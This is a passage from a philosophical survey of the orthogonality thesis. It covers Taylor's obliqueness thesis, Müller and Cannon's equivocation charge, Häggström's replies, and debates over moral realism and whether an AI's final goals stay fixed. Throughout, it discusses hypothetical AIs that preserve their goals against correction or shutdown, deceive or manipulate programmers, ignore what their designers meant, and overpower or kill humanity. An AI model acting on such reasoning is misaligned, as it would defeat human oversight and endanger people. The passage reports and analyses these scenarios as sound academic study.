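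Rewriting its goal can make sense for the machine. Suppose, using invented numbers, that it has a 10% chance of surviving if it keeps its old goal, and would then make 1,000 tons of paperclips. It can expect 0.1 × 1,000 = 100 tons. If it rewrites its goal, it has a 90% chance of surviving but will make only 500 tons, because it will spend half its effort on the programmers. It can then expect 0.9 × 500 = 450 tons, so a machine that wants only paperclips should rewrite its goal. In the story, the machine no longer wants to turn everyone into paperclips by the time it is powerful enough to do so.

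The plan works only if other agents can see at least part of the machine's utility function, since a secret change would reassure nobody. Miller and colleagues add that the machine must care how others treat it. They accept that the full orthogonality thesis applies to a machine far more powerful than everyone else, because it has no need to reassure anyone. A machine with a few powerful neighbors will probably make some changes to its utility function. If many machines are equally powerful and slightly worse results mean destruction, Miller and colleagues expect them to abandon most of their original goals and converge on nearly the same utility function, one suited to influencing other machines.

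Miller and colleagues therefore separate a strong thesis from a weak one. Under the strong thesis, almost any intelligence can go with almost any goal in every environment. Under the weak thesis, each combination is possible in at least one environment. Their cases count only against the strong thesis. Yudkowsky uses "strong" and "weak" differently, since his strong form is about added difficulty and doesn't mention environments.

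Bostrom had already noted that an agent might adopt a final goal of honoring its commitments so that others could trust it. He treated this as an exception to the rule that agents preserve their final goals. Miller and colleagues acknowledge that we could treat most of their cases as exceptions too, but they count them against the orthogonality thesis because the machine has to be intelligent enough to see the advantage. Their argument assumes that a rational agent simply maximizes its utility function, so even people who don't count good judgement as part of intelligence can conclude that intelligence affects which goals an agent ends up with.

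### The obliqueness thesis

In *The Obliqueness Thesis*, Jessica Taylor (2024) argues that greater intelligence tends to change an agent's values without bringing all agents to the same values. She rejects both the strong form of the orthogonality thesis and the view most opposed to it, that final goals converge to a single point as intelligence increases. Taylor takes this opposing view from the philosopher Nick Land and calls it diagonality.

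One of her arguments is that no agent with limited computing power can be perfectly rational in a complicated world, so less intelligent agents tend to have inconsistent preferences, like those of Omohundro's traveler, who keeps driving between three cities. More intelligent agents have a reason to remove the inconsistencies. This connects intelligence with values, but only with whether an agent's preferences fit together, and a passion for paperclips can be as consistent as a concern for human welfare.

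Taylor also argues that we can't always separate an agent's values from its beliefs. Suppose someone loses 1 point by carrying an umbrella and 10 by getting wet. If they think there is a 20% chance of rain, they expect to lose 0.2 × 10 = 2 points without an umbrella, so they take it. Someone who thinks there is a 40% chance of rain but would lose only 5 points by getting wet also expects to lose 2, so they take one too. We can't tell from their behavior whether they differ in beliefs or values. Since intelligence changes beliefs, Taylor doubts that it leaves values unchanged. She considers this one of her weaker arguments, because someone could reply that the part of an agent that responds to evidence changes while another part stays fixed.

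Taylor's model of a mind without this neat division is logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or disproved them. Some statements can't be proved or disproved from a given set of axioms. The method doesn't have to arrive at any particular probability for these, but it adjusts their probabilities over time to make them consistent with one another. She expects an advanced agent's values to behave similarly, changing over time without being bound to end up in one place.

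Taylor's most interesting argument is that goals depend on concepts that an agent may come to doubt as it learns more. People may care about staying the same person and think this means keeping the same atoms, until they learn enough physics to doubt that atoms have individual identities. Similarly, if a machine's goal involved paperclips, its best theory of the world might turn out to have no natural concept of a paperclip. The machine would then have to translate its old goal into new terms, and Taylor knows of no satisfactory general method for doing so.

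But people go on loving their children after learning that children are made of quarks. A paperclip machine might likewise keep a rough way of recognizing paperclips and apply it to whatever physics it discovered, with only a few borderline cases. Taylor's argument makes it more plausible that a strange goal sometimes adds difficulty, but we don't know how much.

Taylor's very rough guess is that intelligence and values are three degrees from diagonal, though she admits it isn't clear what question she is answering. Dai commented that alignment matters as much as ever, as long as superintelligences don't all end up with the same values and only some of those values are acceptable to us. So someone can accept Taylor's conclusion and still worry about the same disasters as Bostrom.

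### Competition between goals

*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* (2026) builds on Taylor's argument and goes further toward Land's view. It accepts that a brilliant paperclip machine is possible but denies that training, self-improvement and competition would plausibly produce one. The machine would have to keep translating "paperclip" into new terms as its understanding of the world changed, resist changes that would make it more adaptable, and defend itself against rivals. The essay argues that these demands would put it at a disadvantage against machines that valued intelligence for its own sake.

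The main problem is that nobody has measured this disadvantage. A paperclip machine could spend billions of years making itself more intelligent because that would lead to more paperclips, so it might behave much like its rivals. If remembering what a paperclip is took very few resources, competition might never remove the goal. One commenter also doubted that competition favors intelligence, since ants are very successful, and small programs that need few resources to copy themselves might beat a few brilliant ones.

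The argument from competition also depends on there being competitors. The essay concedes that a machine with a stupid goal might take control before anyone could stop it, though it adds that staying in control would take continual thought. It also lists observations that would count against its view, such as increasingly capable models keeping their original training targets while their understanding of the world changes. Such observations would hardly matter if the dispute were about the meaning of a word. The essay's view offers people little reassurance, because a machine that valued intelligence above everything might not value us.

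### From possible to likely

Critics of the orthogonality thesis often complain that people defend the modest claim that dangerous agents are possible and then talk as if they had shown that such agents are likely. Suppose developers build 1,000 highly intelligent machines, of which 999 are kind and one wants paperclips. That one machine would confirm that high intelligence can be combined with such a goal, yet anyone who met one of the 1,000 could be fairly confident that it was kind. A commenter on *Contra Nora Belrose on Orthogonality Thesis Being Trivial* observes that the thesis is compatible with any probability of bad goals from 0 to 1.

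Some of the wording encourages the confusion. Many people take "orthogonal" to mean "uncorrelated", and the phrase "freely vary", which Bostrom later dropped, suggests this too. In *General purpose intelligence*, Armstrong argues that high intelligence "provides extremely little constraint" on an agent's possible final goals. This could mean that few combinations of intelligence and final goals are impossible, or that we can infer almost nothing about what an agent wants from how intelligent it is. Armstrong's arguments about what people could build support only the first reading.

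Bostrom did claim that it would be easier to create an AI with a simple goal, such as counting grains of sand, than one with human-like values. That difference in difficulty has some bearing on which kind of AI is more likely to be built. The claim is plausible if programmers have to write the goal in code, since counting is easier to specify than kindness, but much less obvious if they train a system on examples of human behavior. Either way, it is a prediction about engineering, and supporting it requires evidence about the methods people use.

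*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) rejects the paperclip scenario as "highly unrealistic" because it assumes an absolute separation between intelligence and values. The paper points out that intelligence evolved to help organisms survive, so what an organism learns depends on what it needs. This is a good reason to doubt that animals' intelligence developed separately from their values. But although it shows that values guide learning, it doesn't show that learning leads to good values. A machine whose goal was to make paperclips would also learn what it needed, including a lot about steel.

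People can use the thesis to argue for caution without treating what is possible as likely. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) takes it to mean only that training a very capable system doesn't guarantee any particular final goal, such as human welfare or an aversion to power. If most possible final goals also give an agent a reason to seek power, the paper argues, then we shouldn't be *extremely* confident before releasing a system that it won't seek power. This is much weaker than a prediction of disaster, but it could still justify testing a system carefully.

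Armstrong himself expected the thesis to become less useful over time. In the draft of *General purpose intelligence*, he wrote that before anyone knows how to build an advanced AI, we can't rule out many goals for it. As researchers learned which methods work and what developers want, the range of likely goals would narrow. He thought the thesis would "have pretty much collapsed" just before the first human-level AIs, because people could predict either the goals the designers intended or the specific ways they might go wrong.

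## Do arguments about AI danger switch between two meanings of intelligence?

People who use the orthogonality thesis to warn about AI have to combine it with other premises, because the thesis alone doesn't imply that AI is dangerous. The combined argument works only if its words keep the same meaning throughout. Philosophers call the mistake of switching meanings equivocation. For example, feathers are light, and nothing light is dark, but it doesn't follow that no feathers are dark, because "light" refers to weight in the first premise and color in the second.

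Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, argue that the standard case for AI as a threat to human survival makes this mistake with the word "intelligence". They reconstruct the case roughly like this:

- Singularity claim: people may well build a superintelligent AI, and they would not be able to control it.
- Orthogonality thesis: any level of intelligence can go with any goals.
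- Conclusion: superintelligent AI is a threat to the survival of humanity.

Müller and Cannon think both premises are true, but in different senses of "intelligence". In the singularity claim, they take the word to mean general intelligence, the kind people have, but much more of it. In the orthogonality thesis, they take it to mean instrumental intelligence, or skill at finding ways to reach a given goal, which is what goal-neutral definitions measure. An agent with general intelligence can also ask whether its goals are worth having. If each premise is true only in its own sense, the conclusion doesn't follow. General intelligence includes instrumental intelligence, but that doesn't make the argument valid, because the orthogonality thesis would then hold only for that part of the machine's intelligence.

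To repair the argument, Müller and Cannon try using the same meaning of intelligence in both premises. If both premises are about general intelligence, they find the orthogonality thesis hard to believe. A person raised to count grains of sand could think about that goal and give it up, so a far more intelligent machine should be able to do the same. If both premises are about instrumental intelligence, they doubt the singularity claim. AlphaZero plays chess and Go far better than any human, but it threatens no one because its calculations cover only the game.

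They still think instrumental AI could do great damage if people design or use it badly, and they admit they may have missed a sound version of the argument.

We can test whether the word "intelligence" is to blame by restating the argument without it. Suppose people may build a machine so good at science, planning and persuasion that nobody could control it, and a machine with those abilities could have almost any final goal, including a deadly one. It follows, without any word changing its meaning, that building such a machine would be risky unless we have some assurance about which goal it would get. Müller and Cannon came close to this version in *Is the argument that AI is an xrisk valid?*, a LessWrong forum discussion of their paper. They restated the argument in terms of a single system that is both out of human control and able to have any goals, and asked whether one system could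 be both. That question would remain even if everyone agreed on how to use the word "intelligence".

### The foot soldier and the general

Müller and Cannon doubt that one system could be intelligent in both senses, mainly because of frames. A frame is what an agent treats as relevant to its problem. Omohundro's chess robot becomes dangerous only when it looks beyond the board and considers electricity, its opponents and its off switch.

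Müller and Cannon compare a foot soldier with the general of an army. The soldier looks for good ways to carry out an order, and his problem stays the same. The general has to keep working out what the problem is as the battle changes, and she may decide to lose a battle to win the war. Müller and Cannon think a machine would need the general's kind of intelligence to threaten humanity. But they ask why a machine that can notice that electricity is relevant to chess would never notice that it could question its goals.

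The example of the general doesn't count against the orthogonality thesis. Her final goal is to win the war, and it never changes. Winning the battle was an instrumental goal, and she gave it up because doing so helped her win the war. The example would count against the thesis only if she asked whether her side ought to win, and she could command brilliantly without ever asking that. A machine could likewise frame its problems as broadly as possible and still serve one final goal.

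The sand counter example has a similar problem. A participant in the LessWrong discussion pointed out that someone whose parents raised them to make paperclips may only have wanted to please their parents. In that case, when they leave home and stop, they have dropped an instrumental goal. Müller and Cannon's side replied that they had no theory of goals or of how goals relate to one another. Still, their critics can't call every abandoned goal instrumental, because then no human could ever count as having changed a final goal.

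Even if intelligent agents question their final goals, they may reach different answers. Müller and Cannon mention an adult who lets a child win at chess so that both can enjoy the game. Another participant replied that a parent might instead play to win, to teach the child that the world is a hard place. Both parents consider more than the game itself, but they come to opposite conclusions. Müller and Cannon's side answered that they assume the results of reflection are not random. But results can be non-random without being good, or even the same for everyone. An American nationalist and a Chinese nationalist might both become far more intelligent and each stay loyal to their own country, because their loyalties came from history rather than reasoning.

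It is also unclear how general an intelligence has to be before people lose control of it. Dung (2024), in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, notes that an AI might overpower humanity by being better than people in a few strategically important areas. A machine that excelled at hacking and engineering but was hopeless at ethics might be able to do this. Replying to a similar point on LessWrong, Müller and Cannon's side said that a machine would need to be highly general to threaten humanity, and that being so general would rule out orthogonality. They gave no evidence that a machine able to take over must also be able to question its final goals.

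Someone else in the discussion offered AIXItl, the computable version of Hutter's ideal agent, as a counterexample because it would be superintelligent and would never change its goal. The reply was that AIXI can't reason about its goals at all. That seems right, but it helps the critics, since it means an agent could be extremely powerful without being able to reason about its goals. However, AIXItl needs far too much computing power to exist in our universe, so it shows only that such an agent isn't a contradiction.

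### Judging a new goal by the old one

The mathematician Olle Häggström replied to Müller and Cannon within months. In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021), he argues that the case for AI danger needs only instrumental intelligence in both premises.

Müller and Cannon listed four possible reasons why a superintelligent machine might stick with a bad goal. It might be unable to reflect on its goals, be able to reflect on them but never do so, reflect on them but never revise them, or revise them but not act on the new ones. They rejected all four because people sometimes reflect on their goals, revise them and act accordingly.

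Häggström agrees that a superintelligent machine could reflect on its goals, since by definition it can do any kind of thinking that people can. He also agrees that it would act on a revised goal, because he defines a machine's "goal" as whatever it acts to achieve. He leaves open how often the machine would think about its final goal, but his main claim is that it would rarely revise that goal.

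If the paperclip machine considered whether preserving ecosystems would be a better final goal, it would judge both goals by how many paperclips they would produce. It would therefore nearly always keep the goal it had, even though it had reflected on that goal competently.

Häggström's exception is a bargain in which the paperclip machine gives up its final goal. A more powerful AI, whose goal is to preserve ecosystems, captures the machine and can read its source code, so the machine can't fake a change of goal. If the machine adopts the captor's goal, the captor will build and maintain a heap of 10^17 paperclips. If it refuses, the captor will destroy the machine and every paperclip it finds. Accepting leads to more paperclips, so the machine rewrites its final goal.

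(In a footnote, Häggström adds that the bargain depends on how the machine makes decisions. It works if the machine follows either of the two classical decision theories, causal or evidential. It seems to fail if the machine follows functional decision theory, a newer proposal partly motivated by the hope of making agents immune to this kind of blackmail.)

The bargain is a good answer to the claim that instrumental intelligence rules out reflection on final goals. The paperclip machine examines its final goal and even gives it up, all for the sake of paperclips. But the story can't show that a machine would change its goal only for such reasons.

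Häggström goes further and suggests treating all intelligence as instrumental, because he can't think of any aspect of intelligence that wouldn't serve some goal. This doesn't follow as easily as he suggests, because an ability can serve a goal and have other effects too. Someone might learn Japanese to sell more cars in Japan, and end up caring more about Japanese poetry than about cars. Some philosophers have argued that acting rationally is only a matter of choosing suitable means to our ends. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) points out that this view appears to threaten the rational authority of morality, so people who believe in that authority won't accept it as a starting point. Häggström needs only the weaker claim that a machine could have every ability required to escape human control and still judge a new goal by its old one.

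### What a Go machine can think

Müller and Cannon illustrate their complaint with a list of fourteen thoughts that a vastly improved version of AlphaGo, a program that plays Go, might have. People who warn about AI expect it to have four of them: that it could win by bribing its opponent with money from a bank robbery, that it can't win if someone turns it off, that dominating the world would improve its chances, and that killing all humans would too.

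The machine supposedly cannot have the other ten thoughts, which include that winning by better play is more honorable than winning by bribery, that stabbing people hurts them and is best avoided, and that some things are more important than winning at Go. Müller and Cannon think it is arbitrary to suppose that the machine could have the first four thoughts but not these.

Häggström replies that "accessible" could mean either that the machine can consider a thought or that the machine would conclude the thought is true. A superintelligent machine could consider all fourteen thoughts. But intelligence also involves rejecting what is false, so a more intelligent agent is less likely to conclude that the moon is made of green cheese. The Go machine may likewise reject the thought that killing all humans has negative utility because, for this machine, the thought is false. The machine's only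 standard is the number of games it wins, so killing everyone would have a utility of exactly zero if it left that number unchanged.

The distinction is useful, but Häggström's use of it here is less convincing, because he takes "bad" to mean bad for winning at Go. People don't mean that when they think it is bad to kill everyone, and a machine that understood people would know this. Häggström sees the problem and tries readings of "bad" that don't depend on the machine's goal. For example, killing all humans might violate more of the Ten Commandments, or leave the world with less pleasure and more suffering. The machine could agree that both are true and still go ahead, since neither has anything to do with winning at Go.

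This is a better answer, because it separates accepting a thought from caring about it. A LessWrong commenter who believes in objective moral truths argued that the machine may well know that it is wrong to make paperclips at our expense, but that the orthogonality thesis is about its goals, not its beliefs about ethics. Bostrom's thesis doesn't restrict what an agent can think about, so Müller and Cannon's side misread it as implying that an agent can't even consider whether a world with less pain is better.

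Müller and Cannon discuss whether a machine could have moral insight without moral motivation. They say that this view would need a substantial defense, which is fair, and that people who accepted it would no longer need the orthogonality thesis. But the thesis allows for a machine that knows its final goal is bad and pursues it anyway.

They also suggest that defenders of the argument could turn to relativism, the idea that no goal is better than any other, which would leave a machine nothing to discover by reflecting on its goals. They object that nobody who warns about AI has openly assumed relativism or justified it. But Häggström's explanation doesn't require relativism. Even if some goals were better than others and the machine knew which, it would still choose whatever produced the most paperclips.

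### Do final goals stay fixed?

All of this depends on the machine having a stable final goal. The evolutionary biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why such an intelligent machine couldn't see that preserving ecosystems was a worthier goal than making paperclips, and switch. Häggström answered that a machine that did this never had paperclips as its final goal, and that its real goal must have been something like making paperclips until it found something worthier.

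This answer rules out any counterexample, because if reflection led a machine to abandon its final goal, Häggström could always say that its final goal had been something else. He partly concedes this, admitting that his appeal to stable goals like the paperclip machine's has "a bit of circularity" to it. Such goals may be impossible if there are moral truths that any sufficiently intelligent agent would both learn and obey.

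The concession matters more for the orthogonality thesis than for the charge of equivocation. Müller and Cannon claimed that no single notion of intelligence makes both premises true. Häggström describes a machine that has one kind of intelligence, escapes control and keeps a bad goal, which is enough to show that the premises are at least consistent. Whether such a machine could exist is a separate question, and he can't answer it by assuming that final goals are stable. He argues that uncertainty about this lowers the risk but doesn't remove it. He estimated the risk of an existential catastrophe from AI in the next hundred years at around 10%.

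He also reports Armstrong's suggestion that there may be options between these extremes. As a machine reflects, its final goal might stay close to the one it started with, always end up the same regardless of the starting goal, or never settle. It might also settle on one of a limited number of goals. In that last case, designers would have less freedom than the orthogonality thesis suggests, but they could still try to start the machine close to a good one.

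Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, challenge the idea that a rational agent will tend to protect its goals. They argue that an agent that drops a goal is at no point irrational about means, because it pursues the goal until it drops it, and after that the goal is no longer its own.

In an online discussion of *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, one critic gave the example of Marian, who wants to paint a wall blue. The job takes two days, and she will lose interest overnight unless she presses a button that preserves her goal. The critic thinks she is irrational at the moment she decides not to press it, because she still wants a blue wall and is choosing not to have one.

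To illustrate the disagreement, suppose a machine makes 100 paperclips a day for ten days, but after the first day it can switch to wanting cakes and bake 100 a day instead. If it judges the whole future by its present goal, keeping that goal yields 1,000 paperclips and switching yields 100, so it keeps the goal. If it judges each day by the goal it will have that day, all ten days are equally successful either way, so it has no reason to prefer one plan. Another participant noted that a machine that judged the future this way would want to switch to the easiest goal it could find.

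Häggström's paperclip machine judges the whole future by its present goal. Southan and colleagues may be right that rationality alone doesn't require this, but that doesn't make such behavior unlikely. Developers who want machines to finish long projects have a reason to build ones that stick to their goals. One co-author accepted in the discussion that a superintelligent machine might preserve its goals for other reasons, and said the paper doesn't predict that machines will abandon them.

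Dung replies to Müller and Cannon much as Häggström does, arguing that a superintelligent machine could probably reconsider its goals but would usually have no motive to change them. For example, if you want your football team to win, you have a reason not to start supporting the other side, because you might then join it. To explain why people nevertheless change their goals, Dung suggests that our real final goals may be basic drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which we don't revise. This is doubtful, since people have starved themselves for a cause. He also suggests, more plausibly, that intelligence and final goals could be independent in AI systems even if they aren't in humans.

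Dung also says a critic would have to show that an agent needs particular final goals to have or learn certain abilities. Researchers can train a system to maximize almost any score in a video game, but he considers it an open question whether just any reward could produce the wide range of abilities a superintelligence needs. Neither side can settle this by pointing out that "intelligence" is ambiguous. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, for instance, treats intelligence as the knowledge and reasoning an agent uses to achieve its goals, and still rejects the paperclip scenario.

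### The nanny that doesn't care

People had a similar argument several years earlier about machines that follow instructions too literally. In *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, Loosemore (2014) discussed a machine that is told to make people happy and does so by putting everyone on a dopamine drip. He found the story incoherent because the machine is supposed to be too clever for anyone to stop, yet it believes that being kind to people might involve forcing something on them that they violently oppose, which he thought would make us question the sanity of a person who suggested it.

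The computer scientist Bill Hibbard had objected to one of Yudkowsky's examples on the same grounds. Yudkowsky imagined an AI whose goal depended on a neural network trained to recognize smiling human faces. Once the AI was powerful enough, it might fill the galaxy with tiny pictures of smiley faces. Hibbard replied that the AI was apparently intelligent enough to control a galaxy but not to tell a smiley face from a human face.

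By 2013, critics of Loosemore's argument had answered that the machine could know exactly what its programmers meant and not care. It could tell the faces apart, but its goal would still be to produce whatever the network counted as a smile. Telling it to do what we mean wouldn't help unless its programmers had already made it care about what we mean. They would have to do that early on, while it was still too limited to explain their mistakes to them.

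Loosemore thought this indifference was the incoherent part, because an intelligent machine would know that its reasoning could go wrong. If its programmers told it that a design error had led it to a plan they never intended, and it replied "I don't care", it would be treating its own conclusions as infallible. He expected a machine that noticed this contradiction to redesign itself to be safe. *Is the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility Taken Seriously?*, an online reply, objects that he had confused doubting one's logic with doubting one's goal. The machine might accept that its logic could be wrong and still have no way of regarding its goal as mistaken.

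Loosemore is right if the nanny's final goal is to do what its programmers intended. The dopamine drip is then a terrible blunder, and a machine that blundered this badly probably couldn't outwit anyone. But if its final goal is to produce a certain brain chemistry, the drip works, and the machine can take the programmers' protest as evidence of their mistake rather than its own. Similarly, using a tax loophole doesn't make an accountant stupid, and the accountant may understand perfectly well what the legislators intended.

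Loosemore also accused Legg and Hutter of a sleight of hand, because their definition allows people to call a machine like the nanny intelligent. But refusing to call it intelligent would not make it any easier to stop. His better argument was about design. He thought the machines in the frightening stories reason by strict logic from explicit goals, and nobody had built a machine like that with anything close to human abilities. The only existing general intelligences were about seven billion people, whose minds, he thought, work by balancing many weak constraints at once. He expected a machine built this way to take much more context into account, which might well make it less likely to fixate on one badly worded goal. The design wouldn't guarantee good goals, though, since some people pursue terrible ones with great skill.

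People have the same argument about machines that nobody programs with an explicit goal. *What about the experimental result suggesting good behaviors correlate?*, from the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, grants for the sake of argument that an AI might have a concept of goodness worth pursuing. It then argues that nobody knows how to train an AI to reliably pursue one particular concept among those it has. Researchers can test this claim, unlike a claim about what "intelligence" means.

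## Would a more intelligent system see what is right and do it?

If there are facts about right and wrong, a machine that is far better than people at discovering facts might discover those too. It might then see that turning people into paperclips is wrong, and stop. This is probably the best reason to think that intelligence should include moral insight, but it works only if three claims are all true:

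- Moral realism: some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks or wants.
- Discovery: any sufficiently intelligent agent can find out which moral claims are true.
- Moral internalism: whoever truly judges an act to be right is thereby motivated to do it.

Häggström calls this combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order". His version of internalism is stronger than the usual one, because it requires that knowing what is right compel the agent to do it, not just give the agent a slight motivation.

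Suppose the paperclip machine starts thinking about ethics. If there are no moral truths, it can learn everything people believe about morality without finding a fact that counts against making paperclips. If there are moral truths but intelligence doesn't reveal them, it may be brilliant at physics and still get ethics wrong. If it discovers the truths but they don't motivate it, it is like someone who knows every rule of etiquette but has no wish to be polite. If they motivate it only slightly, it may still want paperclips more.

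Even if the Tall Order is true, it might not save us. Häggström considers the possibility that the true morality is hedonistic utilitarianism, which holds that only pleasure and suffering matter. A machine that acted on this would turn as much matter as it could into "hedonium", the arrangement of matter that produces the most pleasure per kilogram per second. Human brains are far from that arrangement, so the machine would kill us all. In his 2014 book, Bostrom suggested a compromise in which people would keep the Milky Way while about a hundred billion other galaxies became hedonium. But designers could choose this compromise only if the Tall Order were at least partly false, because otherwise the machine would do what morality required regardless of what they wanted.

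Some people accept this. Bentham's Bulldog (2023), in *The Orthogonality Thesis is Not Obviously True*, argues that if it would be objectively good for an AI to kill us, we shouldn't try to prevent it. That position is consistent, but most people don't have it in mind when they hope a very intelligent machine will be good.

### Knowing and caring

Two of the three claims are fairly popular among specialists. Dung cites a 2020 survey in which 65% of philosophers who study the nature of morality accepted or leaned toward moral realism, and 41% accepted or leaned toward internalism. If the two views were independent, about 0.65 × 0.41 = 27% would hold both. Dung thinks realists are more likely than others to reject internalism, which would make the real figure lower. This makes sense, because if a moral truth doesn't depend on what anyone wants, it's harder to see why learning it must make someone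 want something.

Many philosophers also accept only a weaker form of internalism, on which moral judgements motivate people who are psychologically normal or practically rational, and a machine might be neither.

Dung argues that even strong internalism wouldn't make a superintelligence safe. He asks us to imagine a professor of moral philosophy who writes excellent papers about what people ought to do but has no desire to do it. Strong internalists usually accept that such a person could exist, but deny that the professor sincerely judges anything to be right or wrong, perhaps because the professor uses "ought" only to report what other people call obligatory. If a superintelligence announced that killing was wrong and then turned everyone into paperclips, they would likewise conclude that it had not made a genuine moral judgement, which Dung says is not comforting.

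A defender could reply that the professor is missing something real. Perhaps, as Pearce believes, nobody fully understands why agony is bad without wanting it to stop. But if moral knowledge includes this motivation, the discovery claim is harder to defend, because we can be less sure that intelligence alone leads to such knowledge. A very intelligent machine could plausibly learn to answer moral questions correctly. It is less obvious that it would also gain the understanding that the professor lacks, since the professor writes excellent papers without it.

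The philosopher Peter Railton has suggested a different connection, which Dung also discusses. Railton cites the cognitive deficits of psychopaths as evidence that people learn to respond to moral considerations and to other features of the world together, and that each kind of learning depends on the other. If AI systems learn in a similar way, most routes to superintelligence might also produce moral sensitivity, and removing it might damage the system's other abilities. Dung replies that being good at moral reasoning doesn't make a system care about morality. This reply is not conclusive, because responding properly to moral considerations may include caring about them. But Railton's suggestion is a hypothesis about learning, and it could be false even if moral realism is true.

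### What is there to discover about Tuesdays?

The pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog begins with Parfit's man, who would choose agony on a future Tuesday over mild pain on any other day. The blogger argues that if this man were fully rational, he would see that the day of the week makes no difference to how bad a pain is, and that a machine vastly smarter than the mathematician John von Neumann would similarly see that pleasure is worth pursuing and paperclips are not.

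The post gives several reasons to expect this. A machine that could take over the world would have to be good at reasoning in general, and ethics is one of the things people reason about. It would also have to know mathematics, and if it can discover truths about numbers, which are not physical objects, perhaps it can discover moral truths too. We can imagine a brilliant machine that rejects evolution, but we expect any brilliant machine that someone actually builds to work out that evolution happened. Bentham's Bulldog thinks we should expect it to work out moral truths as well, and gives the orthogonality thesis only about a 50% chance of being true.

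The comparison with mathematics gives limited support to the claim that a more intelligent system would discover what is right, and less to the claim that it would be motivated to do it. A machine that makes paperclips has a reason to correct its mistakes in calculus, because they will lead it to build bad factories. It may not have the same reason to correct mistaken moral beliefs, since these may not reduce the number of paperclips it makes. It needs to know what people consider wrong in order to predict their behavior, but that is different from knowing what is wrong.

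In the comments, one reader compared possible beliefs to a spider's web with many separate clusters, each of them consistent. In this picture, reasoning moves a thinker toward the nearest cluster, and nothing marks which cluster is true. If this is right, a superintelligence could reason perfectly from a bad starting point and never discover the true morality. Bentham's Bulldog replied that reasoning can also let us grasp new truths, as well as make our existing beliefs more consistent. This disagreement is about moral knowledge, and a definition of intelligence won't settle it.

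The post also offers a wager. Bentham's Bulldog gives moral realism an 85% chance of being true and suggests that if it is false, nothing matters, so we may lose nothing by assuming it is true. That might give people a reason to act as if there were moral truths, but it can't make a machine more likely to discover them, because the machine won't find any if none exist.

Bostrom had already granted, for the sake of argument, that moral facts exist (moral realism) and motivate anyone who fully understands them (internalism). He denied that a more intelligent system would necessarily discover those facts, because an agent might have "impeccable instrumental rationality" and still lack some faculty it needs to understand them. Similarly, an engineer with no ear for music could design an excellent concert hall by measuring how sound travels.

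Bentham's Bulldog answers that skill at choosing means is only one part of reasoning, so we have no special reason to expect a machine to be good at that part alone. This is an argument that a machine without the moral faculty is unlikely, and Bostrom only needs such a machine to be possible, so they could both be right.

Parfit's man is also an odd example of someone who needs more intelligence, because Parfit stipulated that he has no false beliefs. He knows that Tuesday is only part of a conventional calendar, that the pain will be just as bad, and that he is the one who will feel it. Another commenter pointed out that the man's problem is what he wants, so it is circular to assume that a sufficiently intelligent agent would be rational in Parfit's sense. If his preference is irrational, that may be another fact for him to learn. But if we define intelligence to include learning it, we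 haven't shown that a good planner would learn it.

### Learning what a paperclip is

Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, reaches a hopeful conclusion without relying on moral realism or abandoning the usual goal-neutral sense of "intelligence". He begins by arguing that "maximize paperclips" is much too vague to be a complete goal. It leaves open whether staples count, or clips 20 nanometers long, or clips so flimsy that they snap when used, and whether a clip counts if there is no paper left and nobody to use it. Programmers can't answer all such questions in advance, so a machine with even a slightly abstract goal will have to learn what its goal is.

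Learning a final goal seems impossible, though, because the machine would need a standard for getting it right, and that standard would seem to be its real final goal. Petersen answers that the standard can be coherence, meaning how well the machine's beliefs and goals fit together. Coherence can guide the machine's reasoning, but he thinks it is too formal to count as a goal itself. People seem to learn what they want in a similar way. When Scrooge comes to value good cheer more than money, we think he has improved, but there may be no clear answer to whether he has a new final goal or has found a better way to be happy.

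Petersen then argues that an agent's goals must be coherent over time. He borrows an example from the philosopher Sharon Street, in which Hortense is indifferent to pain on future Tuesdays. She schedules painful surgery for a Tuesday to save a little money on anesthetic. She knows that she will be horrified when Tuesday comes and will cancel, so she has to plot against her future self, perhaps by hiring thugs to drag her to the hospital. Bostrom thinks that rational agents usually try to keep their final goals, and Petersen argues that Hortense seems to change hers twice a week. If so, someone like Parfit's man is not an impeccable planner.

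Street herself used the example to defend this indifference as rational, and she described a version that avoids the conflict. Someone who stopped minding pain every Tuesday could sensibly schedule all their operations for that day. Petersen accepts that this person is coherent. So Hortense's trouble comes from the conflict between her present and future selves, which a machine that wanted paperclips every day would not have.

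Petersen then argues from coherence to ethics. A machine that can copy itself may find no sharp line between its future self and a separate descendant with the same goal, so it will want both to carry on its work. Petersen thinks the machine must see that its designers aimed it at their goals just as it aims its successors at its own. Its designers wanted paperclips to hold paper, so it will make useful paperclips and leave some people alive to use them. If its designer was a mad scientist taking revenge on an office supply store, the machine will see that other people's goals shaped hers too. It will end up looking for a coherent set of goals that takes everyone's into account, and Petersen thinks this plausibly is ethical reasoning.

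The step back to the designers is the weakest. A machine has an obvious reason to care what its successors want, because they will decide how many paperclips to make. It has the same reason to care what its designers want only while they can still affect the outcome. It could know exactly why they wanted paperclips and not share their reasons, just as many people know what careers their parents wanted for them and choose others. Coherence alone also doesn't make goals good. Petersen acknowledges that a Caligula who wants as much suffering as possible could, it seems, be perfectly coherent.

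Petersen also admits the argument may not cover simple goals. Programmers might specify an object of a certain alloy, shape and size, and tell the machine to make as many as possible. If a superintelligence can start from a goal that simple, he says, we would still be in serious trouble. He puts the chance that superintelligences will automatically be ethical at about 30%.

### Goals that need a reason

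The philosopher Wolfhart Totschnig questions the assumption that a machine's beliefs about the world do not affect its final goal. In *Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making*, a commentary on his argument, Dennis (2020) describes the popular view that Totschnig rejects, in which a rational agent never chooses to change its goal.

Totschnig thinks Petersen was wrong to make an exception for precisely specified goals. Even technical terms depend on theories. The definition of a meter, for example, refers to light, a vacuum and a second, and physicists may one day understand these differently. Suppose someone had left us instructions to collect phlogiston, a substance that chemists once believed burning things gave off. We could ignore the instructions as meaningless, or try to work out what their author would have wanted if they had known modern chemistry. A machine that understood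 the world far better than we do might often face this choice, and we couldn't predict what it would decide.

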